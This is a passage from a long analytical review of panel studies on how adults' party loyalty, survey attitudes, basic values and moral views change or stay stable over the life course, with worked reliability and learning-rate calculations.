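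Yair Ghitza, Andrew Gelman and Jonathan Auerbach tried to estimate how strongly political events affect voters at every age. They model presidential voting as a running tally of how well or badly each president was doing, with each year weighted by the voter's age at the time. The model uses presidential approval ratings to measure each year's events, so it doesn't need to infer the size of those events from voters' own answers, as Bartels and Jackman's did. Neundorf and Smets report that in an early version by Ghitza and Gelman, the weights were heaviest between the ages of 14 and 24, with peaks at 15 to 16 and 21 to 22.

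The weight of an event in someone's later views depends on both her learning rate when it happened and how much she learns afterwards, because later learning dilutes it. Suppose a woman begins to notice politics at 14 and updates her views once a year. The table gives the share of her view at 50 that comes from the events of a given year.

| How she learns | Share from the year she was 20 | Share from the year she was 40 |
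|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally (a = 1/n) | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Constant learning rate (a = 0.1) | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| a = 0.1 up to 24, then a = 0.02 | 3.9% | 1.6% |

A constant learning rate gives events more weight the later in life they occur, while a running tally weights them all equally. For events in youth to weigh more, the learning rate must fall faster with age than it does in a running tally. If Ghitza and Gelman's curve is right, accumulated experience alone doesn't explain why older voters change less, and something else must reduce how much they learn from politics or how much of it reaches them.

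In the last row, the woman's learning rate falls after 24 to 0.02, a fifth of its youthful level. That drop is steep enough to satisfy Krosnick and Alwin's definition, yet her experiences after 24 still make up 1 − 0.98²⁶, or about 41%, of her view at 50.

It is unclear how far to trust Ghitza and Gelman's curve, because Bartels and Jackman used a similar model and found that the years from 19 to 29 counted for less than average, while one of Ghitza and Gelman's peaks falls within those years. Both pairs found that adolescence matters a great deal, but they agree on little else. Bartels and Jackman were explaining party loyalty, and Ghitza and Gelman were explaining votes, which depend more on who is standing. That difference doesn't obviously explain why the same years should be a low point in one analysis and a high point in the other.

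### The case for lifelong openness

Tom Tyler and Regina Schuller made the main case for lifelong openness in 1991, in *Aging and Attitude Change*. They argued that older people seldom have experiences that would change their minds, and that researchers had mistaken this for a lack of openness. They studied people's dealings with public authorities such as the police. Among those who had such dealings, older and younger people changed their opinions by about the same amount.

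Surveys of whole generations give some support to the view that values keep changing in adulthood. The University of Vermont's *aging liberally* describes a 2007 study of 46,510 Americans, drawn from 25 rounds of the General Social Survey between 1972 and 2004. The study covered attitudes to women and African Americans, to the civil liberties of atheists and gay people, and to privacy. Sociologists followed each birth cohort as it aged and found that cohorts over sixty had changed as well, often by more than younger ones, and mostly towards greater tolerance. Because each round questioned new people, part of that shift could come from less tolerant members of a cohort dying earlier, though deaths seem unlikely to explain all of it.

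David Sears, who did much to define the competing hypotheses, replies in *Whither Political Socialization Research?* (1990) that nobody should be surprised when people change opinions they hardly care about. He argues that persistence is an interesting question only for attitudes with strong feeling behind them, such as those towards America, the Democrats or communism, which he calls symbolic predispositions. On this view, people change their opinions of the local police station easily because they are just judging how it performed. Henry and Sears (2009) report that symbolic racism, a modern form of prejudice mixed with moral beliefs about hard work, becomes more settled across the lifespan, as the theory predicts.

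The distinction seems right, but it could be circular. If an attitude counts as symbolic only when it has proved hard to change, then symbolic attitudes are hard to change by definition. Sears can avoid this by identifying symbolic attitudes in advance by how strongly people feel about them, and his emphasis on emotional attachment suggests that he would.

Sears also found that self-interest had remarkably little effect on adults' policy opinions or votes. If their political attitudes came from what their lives currently reward, a tax rise or a child starting at a local school should have shifted them. This is evidence against the idea that adults stay politically the same only because their circumstances do, since these people's circumstances had changed. It is weaker evidence against reward learning in general. A person's vote almost never decides what tax she pays, but she is regularly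 rewarded for agreeing with her friends about taxes. On Byrnes's account, she should learn her attitudes from that social reward.

### Party loyalty from thirty to retirement

The psychologist Lewis Terman selected a group of gifted children, and researchers kept surveying them as adults. Sears and Funk (1999), in *Evidence of the Long-Term Persistence of Adults' Political Predispositions*, used questionnaires that 1,272 of them filled in between 1940 and 1977, from about the age of thirty to retirement. Party identification and ideology correlated at about 0.80 between one questionnaire and the next, and at 0.65 over the full 37 years. The most common pattern was no change. A substantial minority changed in small but consistent ways, and few switched sides.

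The three-interview method can be extended to four questionnaires. If true stability is the same across each of the three gaps between them, its square is 0.65 ÷ 0.80, which makes stability about 0.90 per gap and reliability about 0.89. True stability from the first questionnaire to the last is then about 0.73. These figures are approximate because the gaps were ten, ten and seventeen years. A correlation of 0.73 means that people's real views at thirty accounted for a little over half of the differences between them at retirement. The rest arose later in adulthood, in a group that Sears and Funk reasonably describe as highly stable.

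Turning these figures into a learning rate requires an assumption about people's surroundings. If each year's experiences had nothing to do with a person's existing views, a true stability of 0.73 over 37 years would need a learning rate of only about 0.008 a year. But if people mostly live among those who agree with them, a year's experiences might reproduce nine-tenths of the view they already hold. Each year would then pull them only a tenth as far, and the same stability would need a learning rate ten times higher, about 0.08. A correlation between questionnaires, however many years apart, can't distinguish learning that has nearly stopped from fairly quick learning among people who agree with each other.

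Sears and Funk acknowledge that the American party system hardly changed for most of the period and that their respondents were unusually intelligent. Towards the end, though, the parties did divide over race. The racial attitudes that respondents had held early in life had come to matter less to their politics, but in the 1970s, when the respondents were in their sixties, those attitudes regained their influence over party and ideology. Some respondents had presumably moved to the party that now suited an attitude they had held since before the war. A survey that asked only about party would have recorded this as a change in values.

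## Hundreds of survey questions put to the same people again

People may hold their party loyalty more or less firmly than their views on abortion or their trust in strangers. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. Between 2006 and 2014 the survey ran three panels, each answering the same questions three times over four years. The questions ranged from gun ownership and churchgoing to whether a doctor may let a terminally ill patient die.

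### Fixed baselines and lasting changes

Suppose a woman rates, from 0 to 10, how far she agrees that a working mother can be as close to her children as a mother who stays at home. She answers 4 in 2006 and 8 in 2008. Kiley and Vaisey set out two accounts of what she will answer next. In the settled dispositions model, each answer is a fixed personal baseline plus a passing influence:

y(t) = U + ν(t)

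U is the baseline, and ν covers everything that affects only one interview, from a story in that week's news to a misheard question. Her 4 and her 8 are equally good clues to U, so the best guess for 2010 is 6. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + ν(t)

Whatever moved her from 4 to 8 had a lasting effect on her view. The best guess for her 2010 answer is therefore 8, and knowing about the earlier 4 doesn't improve it.

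Kiley and Vaisey combined the two in one equation:

E(y3) = α + φβy2 + (1 − φ)βy1

Here y1 and y2 are a person's first two answers, and E(y3) is the best prediction of the third. β measures how predictable the third answer is, from 0 if people answer at random to nearly 1 if they are very consistent. φ is the weight on the second answer, 1 − φ is the weight on the first, and α is a constant that adjusts for the average. With β at 1 and α at 0, the prediction for this woman is 6 if φ is 0.5 (a fixed baseline) and 8 if φ is 1 (full updating). A φ of 0.6 predicts 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4, which is much closer to the fixed baseline.

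They fitted the equation to every question twice, once with φ free to vary and once with φ fixed at 0.5, and checked whether the free version fitted enough better to justify estimating φ. It didn't for 75 of the 183 questions, so they found no sign of lasting change in the answers to those questions. Most estimates of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6.

One question was whether a woman should be able to have a legal abortion if she became pregnant through rape. Its φ was 0.62, higher than for three-quarters of the questions. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched between yes and no from the first interview to the second. If they all had fixed leanings and answered a little unpredictably, half of them, about 129, should have repeated their second answer at the third interview. The actual number was 147. Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample,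 showed evidence of lasting change.

That figure looks about half as large as it should be. People who had changed for good would all have kept their new answer, as would half of the rest. If 37 had changed for good, those 37 and half of the other 220 would have kept their new answer, which makes 147. Lasting change would then be 1.6% of the sample over two years. This is still small, but if everyone faced the same 1.6% chance every two years, 28% of people would change their minds for good at least once over forty years.

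### Which answers changed for good

Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change in fewer than 1% of people on most questions and in no more than 5% on any. The question with the highest φ asked about confidence in the leaders of the executive branch of the federal government. In the panel interviewed in 2008, 2010 and 2012, φ was 0.95, because Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the first two interviews. In the next panel, whose interviews all took place under Obama, φ was 0.57. A voter who trusted one president and not the other may have wanted the same things from a president all along, so changes in answers to this question are poor evidence of changing values.

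Changes in habits were also more likely to last than changes in private opinions. People who started going to church or to bars tended to keep going, and people who bought a gun tended to keep it. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that a person's surroundings sustain such changes, since someone who joins a church makes friends there who make her more likely to keep going. In terms of the update rule, the new friends have changed r.

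At all ages, party identification was highly consistent but also showed more lasting change than any other political question. After thirty, people showed no lasting change in whether they called themselves liberal or conservative. Kiley and Vaisey infer that people bring their party into line with their ideology. This fits the Terman respondents whose old racial attitudes regained influence over their party in the 1970s. Gay rights was the main exception among social issues, with lasting change on all six questions.

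Age mattered less often than the impressionable-years hypothesis suggests. Of the 108 questions with some lasting change, 86 showed no consistent difference between younger and older people. On 14, the young changed more, and on a few of these, including trust in other people, people over thirty showed no sign of lasting change. On the other eight, older people changed more. One of these asked whether ageing parents should live with their children, which people may have little reason to consider until their own parents are old. Kiley and Vaisey think that most views on gender, race and family had settled before respondents reached 18, the survey's minimum age. If so, those views settled by about the age when, in the usual version of the hypothesis, the impressionable years begin.

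### What a φ of 0.5 leaves open

Careless answers push φ towards 0.5, because a passing error looks the same as a passing change of mind. In the earlier three-interview example, nobody has a fixed baseline, since each person's real view starts from their previous one. φ would be 1 if answers were perfectly reliable, but it is 0.62 at the example's reliability of 0.7 and 0.57 at a reliability of 0.5. The last figure is within the range that Kiley and Vaisey found for most questions.

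They acknowledge this bias, but it can't explain everything they found. Across their questions, φ correlated only weakly (0.165) with published estimates of reliability. People answered the question on legalising marijuana consistently, yet their answers showed only weak signs of lasting change.

φ also doesn't measure change that everybody shares. If the whole country moves two points in the same direction, α changes and φ does not. This matters because Kiley and Vaisey conclude from low values of φ that opinion on subjects such as marijuana has shifted mainly through cohort replacement.

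The settled dispositions model also doesn't specify where the baseline comes from. With one relevant experience a week, Cleo would keep less than 0.002% of her earlier view from one interview to the next (0.9¹⁰⁴). If her life went on as before, she would relearn the same view, and φ would be 0.5, the same as for Ann, who has stopped learning.

### A second method

A year later, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) reanalysed the same 183 questions with structural equation models, the general method that Krosnick and Alwin had used on the election panels. Krosnick and Alwin had assumed that a person's real attitude at each interview starts from the one before. Vaisey and Kiley fitted models with a fixed baseline as well as models with updating, and compared how well they reproduced the answers. With a fixed baseline, the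 first and third interviews should resemble each other as closely as neighbouring ones do, while with updating the resemblance should fade as the gap grows.

They analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 combinations of question and panel, as a few questions did not appear in every panel. A settled dispositions model fitted best in 71% of these combinations and an active updating model in 16%. Neither fitted clearly better in the other 13%.

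Of the 176 questions that all three panels answered, 69 favoured settled dispositions in every panel. Only three favoured active updating in every panel: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar. (One sentence in the discussion mistakenly assigns the 69 to active updating, but the results section and an earlier sentence of the discussion both assign them to settled dispositions.) Another 58 questions favoured each model in at least one panel. Vaisey and Kiley say that a few more or fewer respondents can tip a question from one model to the other, and take this as a sign that the evidence for updating is weak even for questions that favour it. This sensitivity is also a reason not to rely heavily on any single question's classification.

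Their strictest test assumed that nobody had changed permanently and that the national average hadn't moved. This model fitted 83% of the combinations acceptably, which partly answers the worry about shared change, at least over four years.

The method also has a bias in the other direction, which they also acknowledge, because some people misreport their views in the same way every time. A man who agrees with almost any statement an interviewer reads out will give much the same answers in 2006 and 2010, even if his opinions have changed. His habit of agreeing becomes part of U and is mistaken for a settled disposition.

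Vaisey and Kiley warn that "settled" does not mean "unable to change", since people might still change permanently if their circumstances did. But they offer some evidence that constant circumstances are not the only thing keeping adults the same. They write that if new friends and other local changes do shift people's attitudes durably, this happens too rarely to detect on most of the issues they studied. A woman who learned as fast as Cleo would soon show the effect of new friends, unless she chose friends who already agreed with her.

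### Longer panels and personal trends

*Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used 428 measures of attitudes, values and behaviour from six panels in Australia, Germany, Britain, Switzerland and the United States, covering periods of 3 to 36 years. Lersch called the choice between Kiley and Vaisey's two models a "needless dichotomy" and added a third, the life course adaption model. In this model, each person has a baseline, as in the settled dispositions model, but also an individual trend that moves them slowly up or down over the years.

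The table shows each model's predicted answers for someone who starts at 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, if an event raises her answer by two points at the second interview. In the last row, her personal trend is half a point per interview.

| Model | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled dispositions | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Active updating | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Life course adaption | 5 | 7.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 7 |

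Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues (2023) summarise Lersch's results in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*. The life course adaption model fitted best for 297 of the 428 measures, the settled dispositions model for 112, and the active updating model for none. The rest were inconclusive. So at least some people changed in a lasting way on about 70% of the measures.

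People changed slowly, by about 0.07 standard deviations on average over ten years. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile, and fifty years at the same pace would move them to about the 64th. Lersch describes lasting changes as relatively small compared with the stable differences between people. He also found that answers fluctuated substantially from year to year, and that people in younger generations varied more in how they changed.

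The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kiley and Vaisey also found some lasting change on most questions, and about a quarter of Lersch's measures showed none. They differed mainly in how they treated small amounts of change. Each question counted as either "change" or "no change", so a question on which 1% of people changed could fall in the same category as one on which 20% did.

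### How much of the difference between people is change

Kiley and Vaisey joined Edelmann, Turgut Keskintürk and Isabella Bouklas in replacing the piles with a number. They combined the General Social Survey with Lersch's six panels, which gave them 609 questions, and fitted his model to each. They then divided the variation in people's answers into three parts. V(D) is the share that comes from stable differences between people, which they measure at the midpoint of each person's years in the panel. V(C) is the further share that the model explains once each person can follow her own trend. The remainder consists of errors and passing moods, and they leave it out of the final measure:

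ω = V(C) / (V(C) + V(D))

If trends explain 0.06 of the variation and stable differences 0.60, ω is 0.06 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.09. The other 0.34 is noise.

That example is close to the typical question. The median ω across the 609 questions was 0.094, the middle half ranged from 0.053 to 0.139, and the highest was 0.26. About 6% of questions were above 0.20. On average, noise accounted for more than four times as much variation as lasting change did. *Three Papers on Culture, Time, and Attitudes*, Kiley's 2021 doctoral dissertation, found a similar pattern in 544 questions from ten panels. People's attitudes were stable on average over the long term, but this often hid a lot of instability from one interview to the next.

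The table gives a selection of the results. Because of rounding, some rows don't add up to exactly 1.

| Question | Panel | V(D) | V(C) | Noise | ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the executive branch | General Social Survey (US) | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Lying in one's own interest | Swiss Household Panel | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Importance of good friends | British Household Panel Survey | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
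| Importance of having children | British Household Panel Survey | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Party identification | General Social Survey (US) | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Legalising marijuana | General Social Survey (US) | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Whether people can be trusted | General Social Survey (US) | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

The questions with the highest ω mostly concern either things that change outside the person, such as who is in government, or how satisfied people are with their lives and finances. Questions about religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties are at the low end. But a few questions about what people care about are near the top. In the British panel, which ran from 1991 to 2008, ω was 0.20 for the importance of good friends and of a good job, and 0.19 for the importance of money. These questions are closer to what people care about than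 questions about marijuana are, and the answers moved about twice as much as the typical answer, relative to how much people differ. Some of this may reflect circumstances, since a good job presumably matters less to someone about to retire.

Party identification has a low ω but showed more lasting change than the other political questions in Kiley and Vaisey's first study. Both results are right because φ and ω measure different things. Americans differ widely in party identification and seldom change it, so change explains little of the difference between them, and ω is small. When they do give a new answer, it's often a real change, so φ is high.

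Longer panels tend to give higher values of ω. When Edelmann and colleagues recalculated ω for 249 questions without each person's last interview, it was lower for nearly all of them. For trust in other people, ω was 0.00 in the four-year American panels, but 0.12 in the British Household Panel Survey and 0.13 in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a much longer American study. The wording of the question also differed between surveys, so the comparison is rough, but a zero over four years doesn't establish that people's trust has stopped changing.

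Edelmann and colleagues first posted *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* in October 2023. A later version covers 610 questions and pays more attention to nonlinear change. It still concludes that change within people is common but explains little of the systematic variation in their answers.

### How small is 0.09?

A ratio of variances makes movement look smaller than it is, because variance squares distances. Suppose four people answer a question three times without error. Two average 3 and two average 5. In each pair, one person rises by half a point from one interview to the next (answering 2.5, 3 and 3.5, for instance) and the other falls by half a point. Everyone has moved a full point, half the distance between the pairs' averages. Yet V(D) is six times as large as V(C), and ω is only 1 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.14. If everyone had moved by about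 0.8 of a point, ω would be about 0.094, the median.

This is hard to reconcile with a change of 0.07 standard deviations per decade, since the standard deviation of these people's averages is exactly 1 point. The 0.07 figure may understate movement if some people's increases partly cancel out other people's decreases. ω may overstate it, because a trend line fitted to three or four answers will follow some of the errors in them. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of how far a typical adult moves.

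The definition of a stable difference is a bigger problem for the comparison with a system that stops learning. V(D) reflects everything that happened to people before their first interview, including decades of adult life. If a man became religious at forty and joined a panel at forty-five, his faith counts toward V(D) just as it would if he had grown up religious. Among Sears and Funk's respondents, nearly half of the political differences at retirement arose after thirty. A four-year panel that began when they were sixty would have counted almost all of those later differences as stable.

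Edelmann and colleagues say that V(D) includes experiences at any age before the panel. They nevertheless conclude that, on questions such as abortion and civil liberties, the differences between adults seem to come mainly from childhood, adolescence and early adulthood. Their measure doesn't establish this, because it shows only that people's answers change little during the panel, which usually begins well after their early adulthood. Connecting a small ω to early life requires assuming that people changed as little in the decades before the panel as they did during it. That may be true, but the long studies of voters suggest that small changes add up.

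They also compared Americans with and without a university degree. On more than 80% of the General Social Survey questions, ω was smaller for graduates. Most of the gaps were under two percentage points, but on the question of whether people called themselves liberal or conservative, ω was almost four times as high among non-graduates. This resembles Jennings and Stoker's finding about the politically active members of the class of 1965, and the same explanations are possible. Graduates may have encountered more political argument by the time they were interviewed, or they may have differed before they enrolled.

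Edelmann and colleagues leave open why adults change so little. Situations that change people permanently may be rare in adulthood, or adults may encounter many of them but respond less than they did when younger. The study divided up the variation in people's answers but did not relate it to what happened to each person between interviews, so either explanation could produce the median of 0.094.

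## Basic values and moral views in long panels

Most survey questions in those panels concern a single subject, such as abortion or the president. Basic values come closer to what a person cares about, because they apply in every part of life. Shalom Schwartz holds that people everywhere share the same ten basic values but rank them differently. He arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite.

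Self-direction (thinking and acting independently) and stimulation are on one side of the circle and together make up openness to change. Security, conformity and tradition are on the opposite side and make up conservation. A second axis runs from self-enhancement to self-transcendence. Self-enhancement consists of power and achievement, and self-transcendence consists of benevolence (care for people close to oneself) and universalism (care for all people and for nature). Hedonism lies between openness to change and self-enhancement.

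*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) describes the two questionnaires usually used to measure basic values. In the Schwartz Value Survey, people rate 57 terms from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). In the Portrait Value Questionnaire, they read short descriptions of imaginary people, such as a woman who badly wants to be successful, and say how similar each one is to themselves.

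Because most people rate nearly everything as important, researchers usually measure a person's priorities by subtracting her average rating from each of her ratings. Suppose a woman rates nine values at 5, and ten years later she raises security to 6. Her average rises to 5.11, so her score for security goes from 0 to 0.89. Her other eight scores fall to −0.11, although she cares about those values as much as before. If she had raised all nine ratings by a point, none of her scores would have changed, so the method misses any change in how much she cares about things overall.

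### Two analyses of one Dutch panel

In *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people who were aged 16 to 84 in 2008. Participants rated items such as "an exciting life" and "family security" seven times over 12 years. The researchers used these ratings to score nine of Schwartz's ten values, leaving out tradition.

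People's rankings of the nine values stayed fairly similar between 2008 and 2020. The average similarity between a person's two rankings was 0.61, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Baby boomers (born 1946 to 1964) averaged 0.64, and Millennials (born 1980 to 1992) averaged 0.48.

The study's growth models also give an average yearly change for each generation. The table shows these rates multiplied by twelve for a woman without higher education, on items rated from 1 to 7.

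| Value | Born 1925–1945 | Born 1946–1964 | Born 1965–1979 | Born 1980–1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | +0.10 | −0.17 | −0.30 | −0.55 |
| Power | +0.08 | −0.10 | −0.20 | −0.43 |
| Security | +0.04 | +0.18 | +0.17 | +0.36 |
| Universalism | −0.01 | +0.06 | +0.12 | +0.20 |
| Self-direction | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.11 | +0.20 |

Hedonism, achievement and conformity did not change significantly in any generation. Stimulation fell by about 0.7 of a standard deviation among Millennials and about 0.2 among baby boomers, measured against the lasting differences between people of the same generation, sex and education. The Millennial decline would move someone from the middle of that group to about the 24th percentile.

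Leijen and colleagues emphasise that most of the change occurred in Millennials, who were aged 16 to 28 at the start, so many were in their impressionable years. But the next older generation, aged 29 to 43, moved about half as far on every value in the table. They should have moved much less if openness to change drops steeply at about 25, and as far as the Millennials if it stays constant.

A running tally of experience comes closer to matching the observed changes. Suppose the tally starts at age 14. By 2020, the years since 2008 make up 12 of the 20 years in the tally of someone who was 22 in 2008, the middle of the Millennials' range. They make up 12 of 34 years for someone who was 36, and 12 of 51 for someone who was 53. These people should have moved 60%, 35% and 24% of the way towards whatever the new experiences reward, and the observed changes in stimulation shrink with age at a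 similar rate. However, the oldest generation should have moved about 18% of the way and hardly changed at all. The calculation also assumes that every generation met equally new circumstances. Millennials were finding jobs and partners, so they may have changed more partly because more happened to them.

*Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) used the same panel but included everyone aged 25 to 70 who had given usable answers at least once between 2008 and 2019. These 10,860 people answered about three times each on average. The first team had kept only the 24% of the original respondents who answered every time, and people who respond that reliably might also have unusually steady values.

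The larger group's values changed slowly. The relative importance of universalism rose by 0.021 standard deviations a year, or about 0.23 over eleven years, enough to move someone from the 50th to the 59th percentile. Stimulation and achievement each fell by about 0.17 over the same period, and hedonism rose by 0.09. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found no significant average change in conformity, benevolence or self-direction, but younger adults came to care more about conformity and benevolence, and older adults less.

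Universalism rose about as fast among people who joined the panel at 59 as among those who joined at 39, so the older group was still responding to something, whether growing older or events in the news. But they may not have come to care more about strangers, because one of the three items measuring universalism was "a world at peace", which people might rate more highly when they hear more about wars.

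Women gave more weight than men to universalism and benevolence, by about 0.31 standard deviations each, and less weight to achievement and stimulation, by about the same amount. Both sexes still ranked the values in much the same order. Men and women changed at similar rates on most values, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu conclude that the gender differences mainly form before 25.

The two teams disagree about why older and younger people have different values. Leijen and colleagues attribute most of the gap to generation, and Smallenbroek and Stanciu attribute most of it to ageing. Data from one country over a dozen years can't settle this, because age, period and cohort effects are hard to separate in any survey. Both teams did find that individuals changed. Smallenbroek and Stanciu are reassured that two teams reached similar results with different methods, but both used the same panel,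 so any peculiarity of the Netherlands in those years would affect both results.

They also found that people's raw ratings of every value tended to rise when the economy grew and fall when unemployment rose. Subtracting each person's average rating removes most of this shared movement. It is hard to say whether these people cared more about everything in good times or just answered more enthusiastically.

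### Peace activists and other Germans

Smallenbroek, Stanciu and their German colleagues analyzed data from two longer panels. The first, Life under Nuclear Threat, began in 1985 as a survey of children and adolescents. The Berlin authorities would not let the researchers draw a representative sample through schools, so teachers and activists passed the questionnaire on to young people they knew. The analysis covers 242 participants, who were 28 on average when the study first measured their values in 1999 and 46 at the last interview. The second, the German Socio-Economic Panel, is a representative survey of households. The analysis uses 7,833 of its West German participants born between 1966 and 1978, whose average age went from 21 in 1990 to 45 in 2016.

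The table gives the change over the whole period in standard deviations, using the spread of answers at the first interview.

| Value group | Activists, from 28 to 46 | General population without degrees, from 21 to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation | +0.38 | +0.56 |
| Openness to change | 0.00 (after a dip of 0.13) | −0.73 |
| Self-enhancement | −0.15 | −0.73 |
| Self-transcendence | +0.19 | +0.31 |

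Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that values continue to develop throughout adulthood, but more slowly than in earlier life. In the general population, values were fairly stable from 21 to 26, and most of the change took place between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties. This fits poorly with an impressionable period that ends at twenty-five. Many people marry, have children and settle into careers in their late twenties and early thirties, so those events may have caused the change in values.

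Some of the change may come from how the household survey measured conservation. It did not use Schwartz's questionnaires, but measured conservation by how important people considered a happy relationship and having children. In a separate test with 1,027 people who answered all three questionnaires, this measure lay closer to an item about modesty than to the other conservation items. A new mother who now says that children are very important to her has changed, but she does not necessarily value tradition or social order more. The sample also changed. Only 22% gave answers that spanned all 26 years, and many of those who joined in 2010 came from a separate study of families, who probably valued children more to begin with.

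Smallenbroek and colleagues say that we can't generalize from the activists to the wider population. Those who remained had taken part without pay for some thirty years, 61% had a degree, and 13% had a doctorate. Their record shows that some adults' values change after 28, but not how many adults are like them. Their openness to change recovered in their forties, following a different course from that of other Germans.

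Smallenbroek and colleagues also support their conclusion by noting that about 45% of the variation in the activists' answers was between one person's answers at different times, which they attribute to change. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because carelessness and passing moods also make answers vary from one interview to the next. If the reliability of the answers were 0.55 and no one's values ever changed, 45% of the variation would still be within people. The trends they fitted to individuals are a better guide to lasting change. These explained only about 3% to 6% of the variation among the activists and about 5% in the general population, or 10% for conservation.

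### Values that people hold strongly

Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, asked 2,875 Australian adults to pick the most and least important value in each of 21 sets of five, instead of rating the values. The same people repeated the task two years later. Their value scores on the two occasions correlated at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.75 for personality traits.

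Lake and colleagues then estimated the correlation separately at different points in the range of each value, and found that values were more stable when people considered them more important. For control over resources, a form of power, the correlation was 0.25 around the 20th percentile of importance and 0.92 around the 80th. The average across all values was 0.77 at the 80th percentile, about the same as the 0.74 for traits. Traits were roughly as stable at both ends of their range, with small dips at the extremes.

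Their explanation is that people act on the values they hold strongly, and each act strengthens the value. A man who cares strongly about helping others keeps helping them, finds it rewarding, and goes on caring. This resembles the earlier account of people choosing surroundings that confirm their values. If avoidance also kept values stable, weak values should be stable too, because someone who doesn't care about excitement rarely does anything that could change her mind. The low correlations at the bottom of the range suggest that avoidance does little to keep values fixed over two years, although careless answering could also produce them.

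Part of the pattern could come from the scoring. Each score is based on the square root of the ratio of times a person picked a value as most important to times she picked it as least important, and runs from 0.25 to 4. This stretches the top of the scale, so correlations would be higher there even if everyone's score varied by the same proportion between the two occasions. Lake and colleagues found similar results when they compared neighbouring values using ordinary ratings, so the scoring is probably not the whole explanation. Benevolence and security were exceptions, as their stability rose little or not at all with importance. Lake and colleagues suggest that social norms push almost everyone to act on these two values, however much they personally care about them.

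### Values compared with political attitudes

The raw correlations make basic values look much less stable than political views. In the Dutch panel, value scores twelve years apart correlated at 0.44. Among the gifted Californians whom Sears and Funk studied, party identification and ideology correlated at about 0.80 between questionnaires at least ten years apart.

Much of the difference is measurement error. Scores in the Dutch panel correlated at 0.53 between neighbouring interviews, which were two years apart on average, and at 0.44 over twelve years. If true stability is the same every year, the ten extra years reduced the correlation by a factor of 0.44 ÷ 0.53 ≈ 0.83. True stability is then about 0.98 a year, or 0.80 over twelve years, and reliability is only about 0.55. The same method gives a true stability of 0.73 over 37 years for Sears and Funk's respondents, which is 0.90 over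 twelve. Those respondents were already about thirty on average at the first questionnaire, whereas the Dutch panel includes teenagers. The Dutch baby boomers, who were between 44 and 62 at the start, are a fairer comparison. Their twelve-year correlation of 0.47 gives a true stability of 0.84 if their answers were as reliable as everyone else's.

Reliability can also be estimated from how closely the items in each Dutch scale agree with one another. This gives an average reliability of about 0.69, and dividing by that gives a twelve-year stability of only 0.64, which is lower than the earlier estimates. But a passing mood affects all the items that a person answers in one sitting, so this method counts mood changes as real changes in values. The higher figures are more relevant to the comparison with a system that stops learning, because that comparison concerns lasting changes.

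Americans' party loyalty is unusually stable, but values look about as steady as more ordinary opinions. In Smallenbroek and Stanciu's analysis of Dutch data, lasting differences between people explained 41% to 57% of the variation in scores, and trends in each person's scores over time explained 1% to 2%. Trends therefore account for 2% to 5% of the variation that isn't noise, compared with 9.4% for the median question in the panels that Edelmann and colleagues studied. The Dutch figure is probably too low, since most people answered only a few times and longer panels give higher figures.

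On this evidence, basic values are probably somewhat less stable than party loyalty and at least as stable as most other political opinions. This refers to rank-order stability, which does not reflect changes shared by a whole population, such as the Dutch rise in universalism.

### Moral views

Evidence on moral views is much thinner. Each study below compares people of different ages at one time, follows the same people for at most a couple of years with a weak questionnaire, or stops before its participants reach thirty.

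Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt helped to develop, holds that moral judgements come from innate intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations* (2017), Smith, Alford and colleagues measured these five foundations in Australian twins twice, about two years apart, and found that individuals' scores varied substantially between the two surveys. They also found little evidence that the scores are heritable or that changes in them explain changes in political attitudes.

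Haidt, in *Are moral foundations heritable?*, replied that nothing could be concluded about stability, because the first questionnaire used only two items for each foundation. In his own data from 28,596 people, mostly Americans, those two-item scales had an average reliability of 0.53, compared with 0.74 for the full questionnaire. The second interview used a better scale, with a reliability of 0.71 in his data. With reliabilities of 0.53 and 0.71, scores from the two interviews would correlate at only about 0.61 even if nobody had changed. Haidt's objection about stability seems right, although Smith and colleagues reported better reliability in their own sample than he found in his.

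Foundation scores may also be a poor measure of the values that underlie people's politics. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith (2019) found in *Ideology Justifies Morality* that political beliefs predicted moral foundations better than the foundations predicted political beliefs. So a person who changes party may adjust her answers about loyalty and authority to match her new party.

*Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 492,298 people in which older people scored slightly higher on every moral foundation. The average correlation with age was 0.06, so age accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation in people's scores. Even this small association could reflect people's generation rather than aging.

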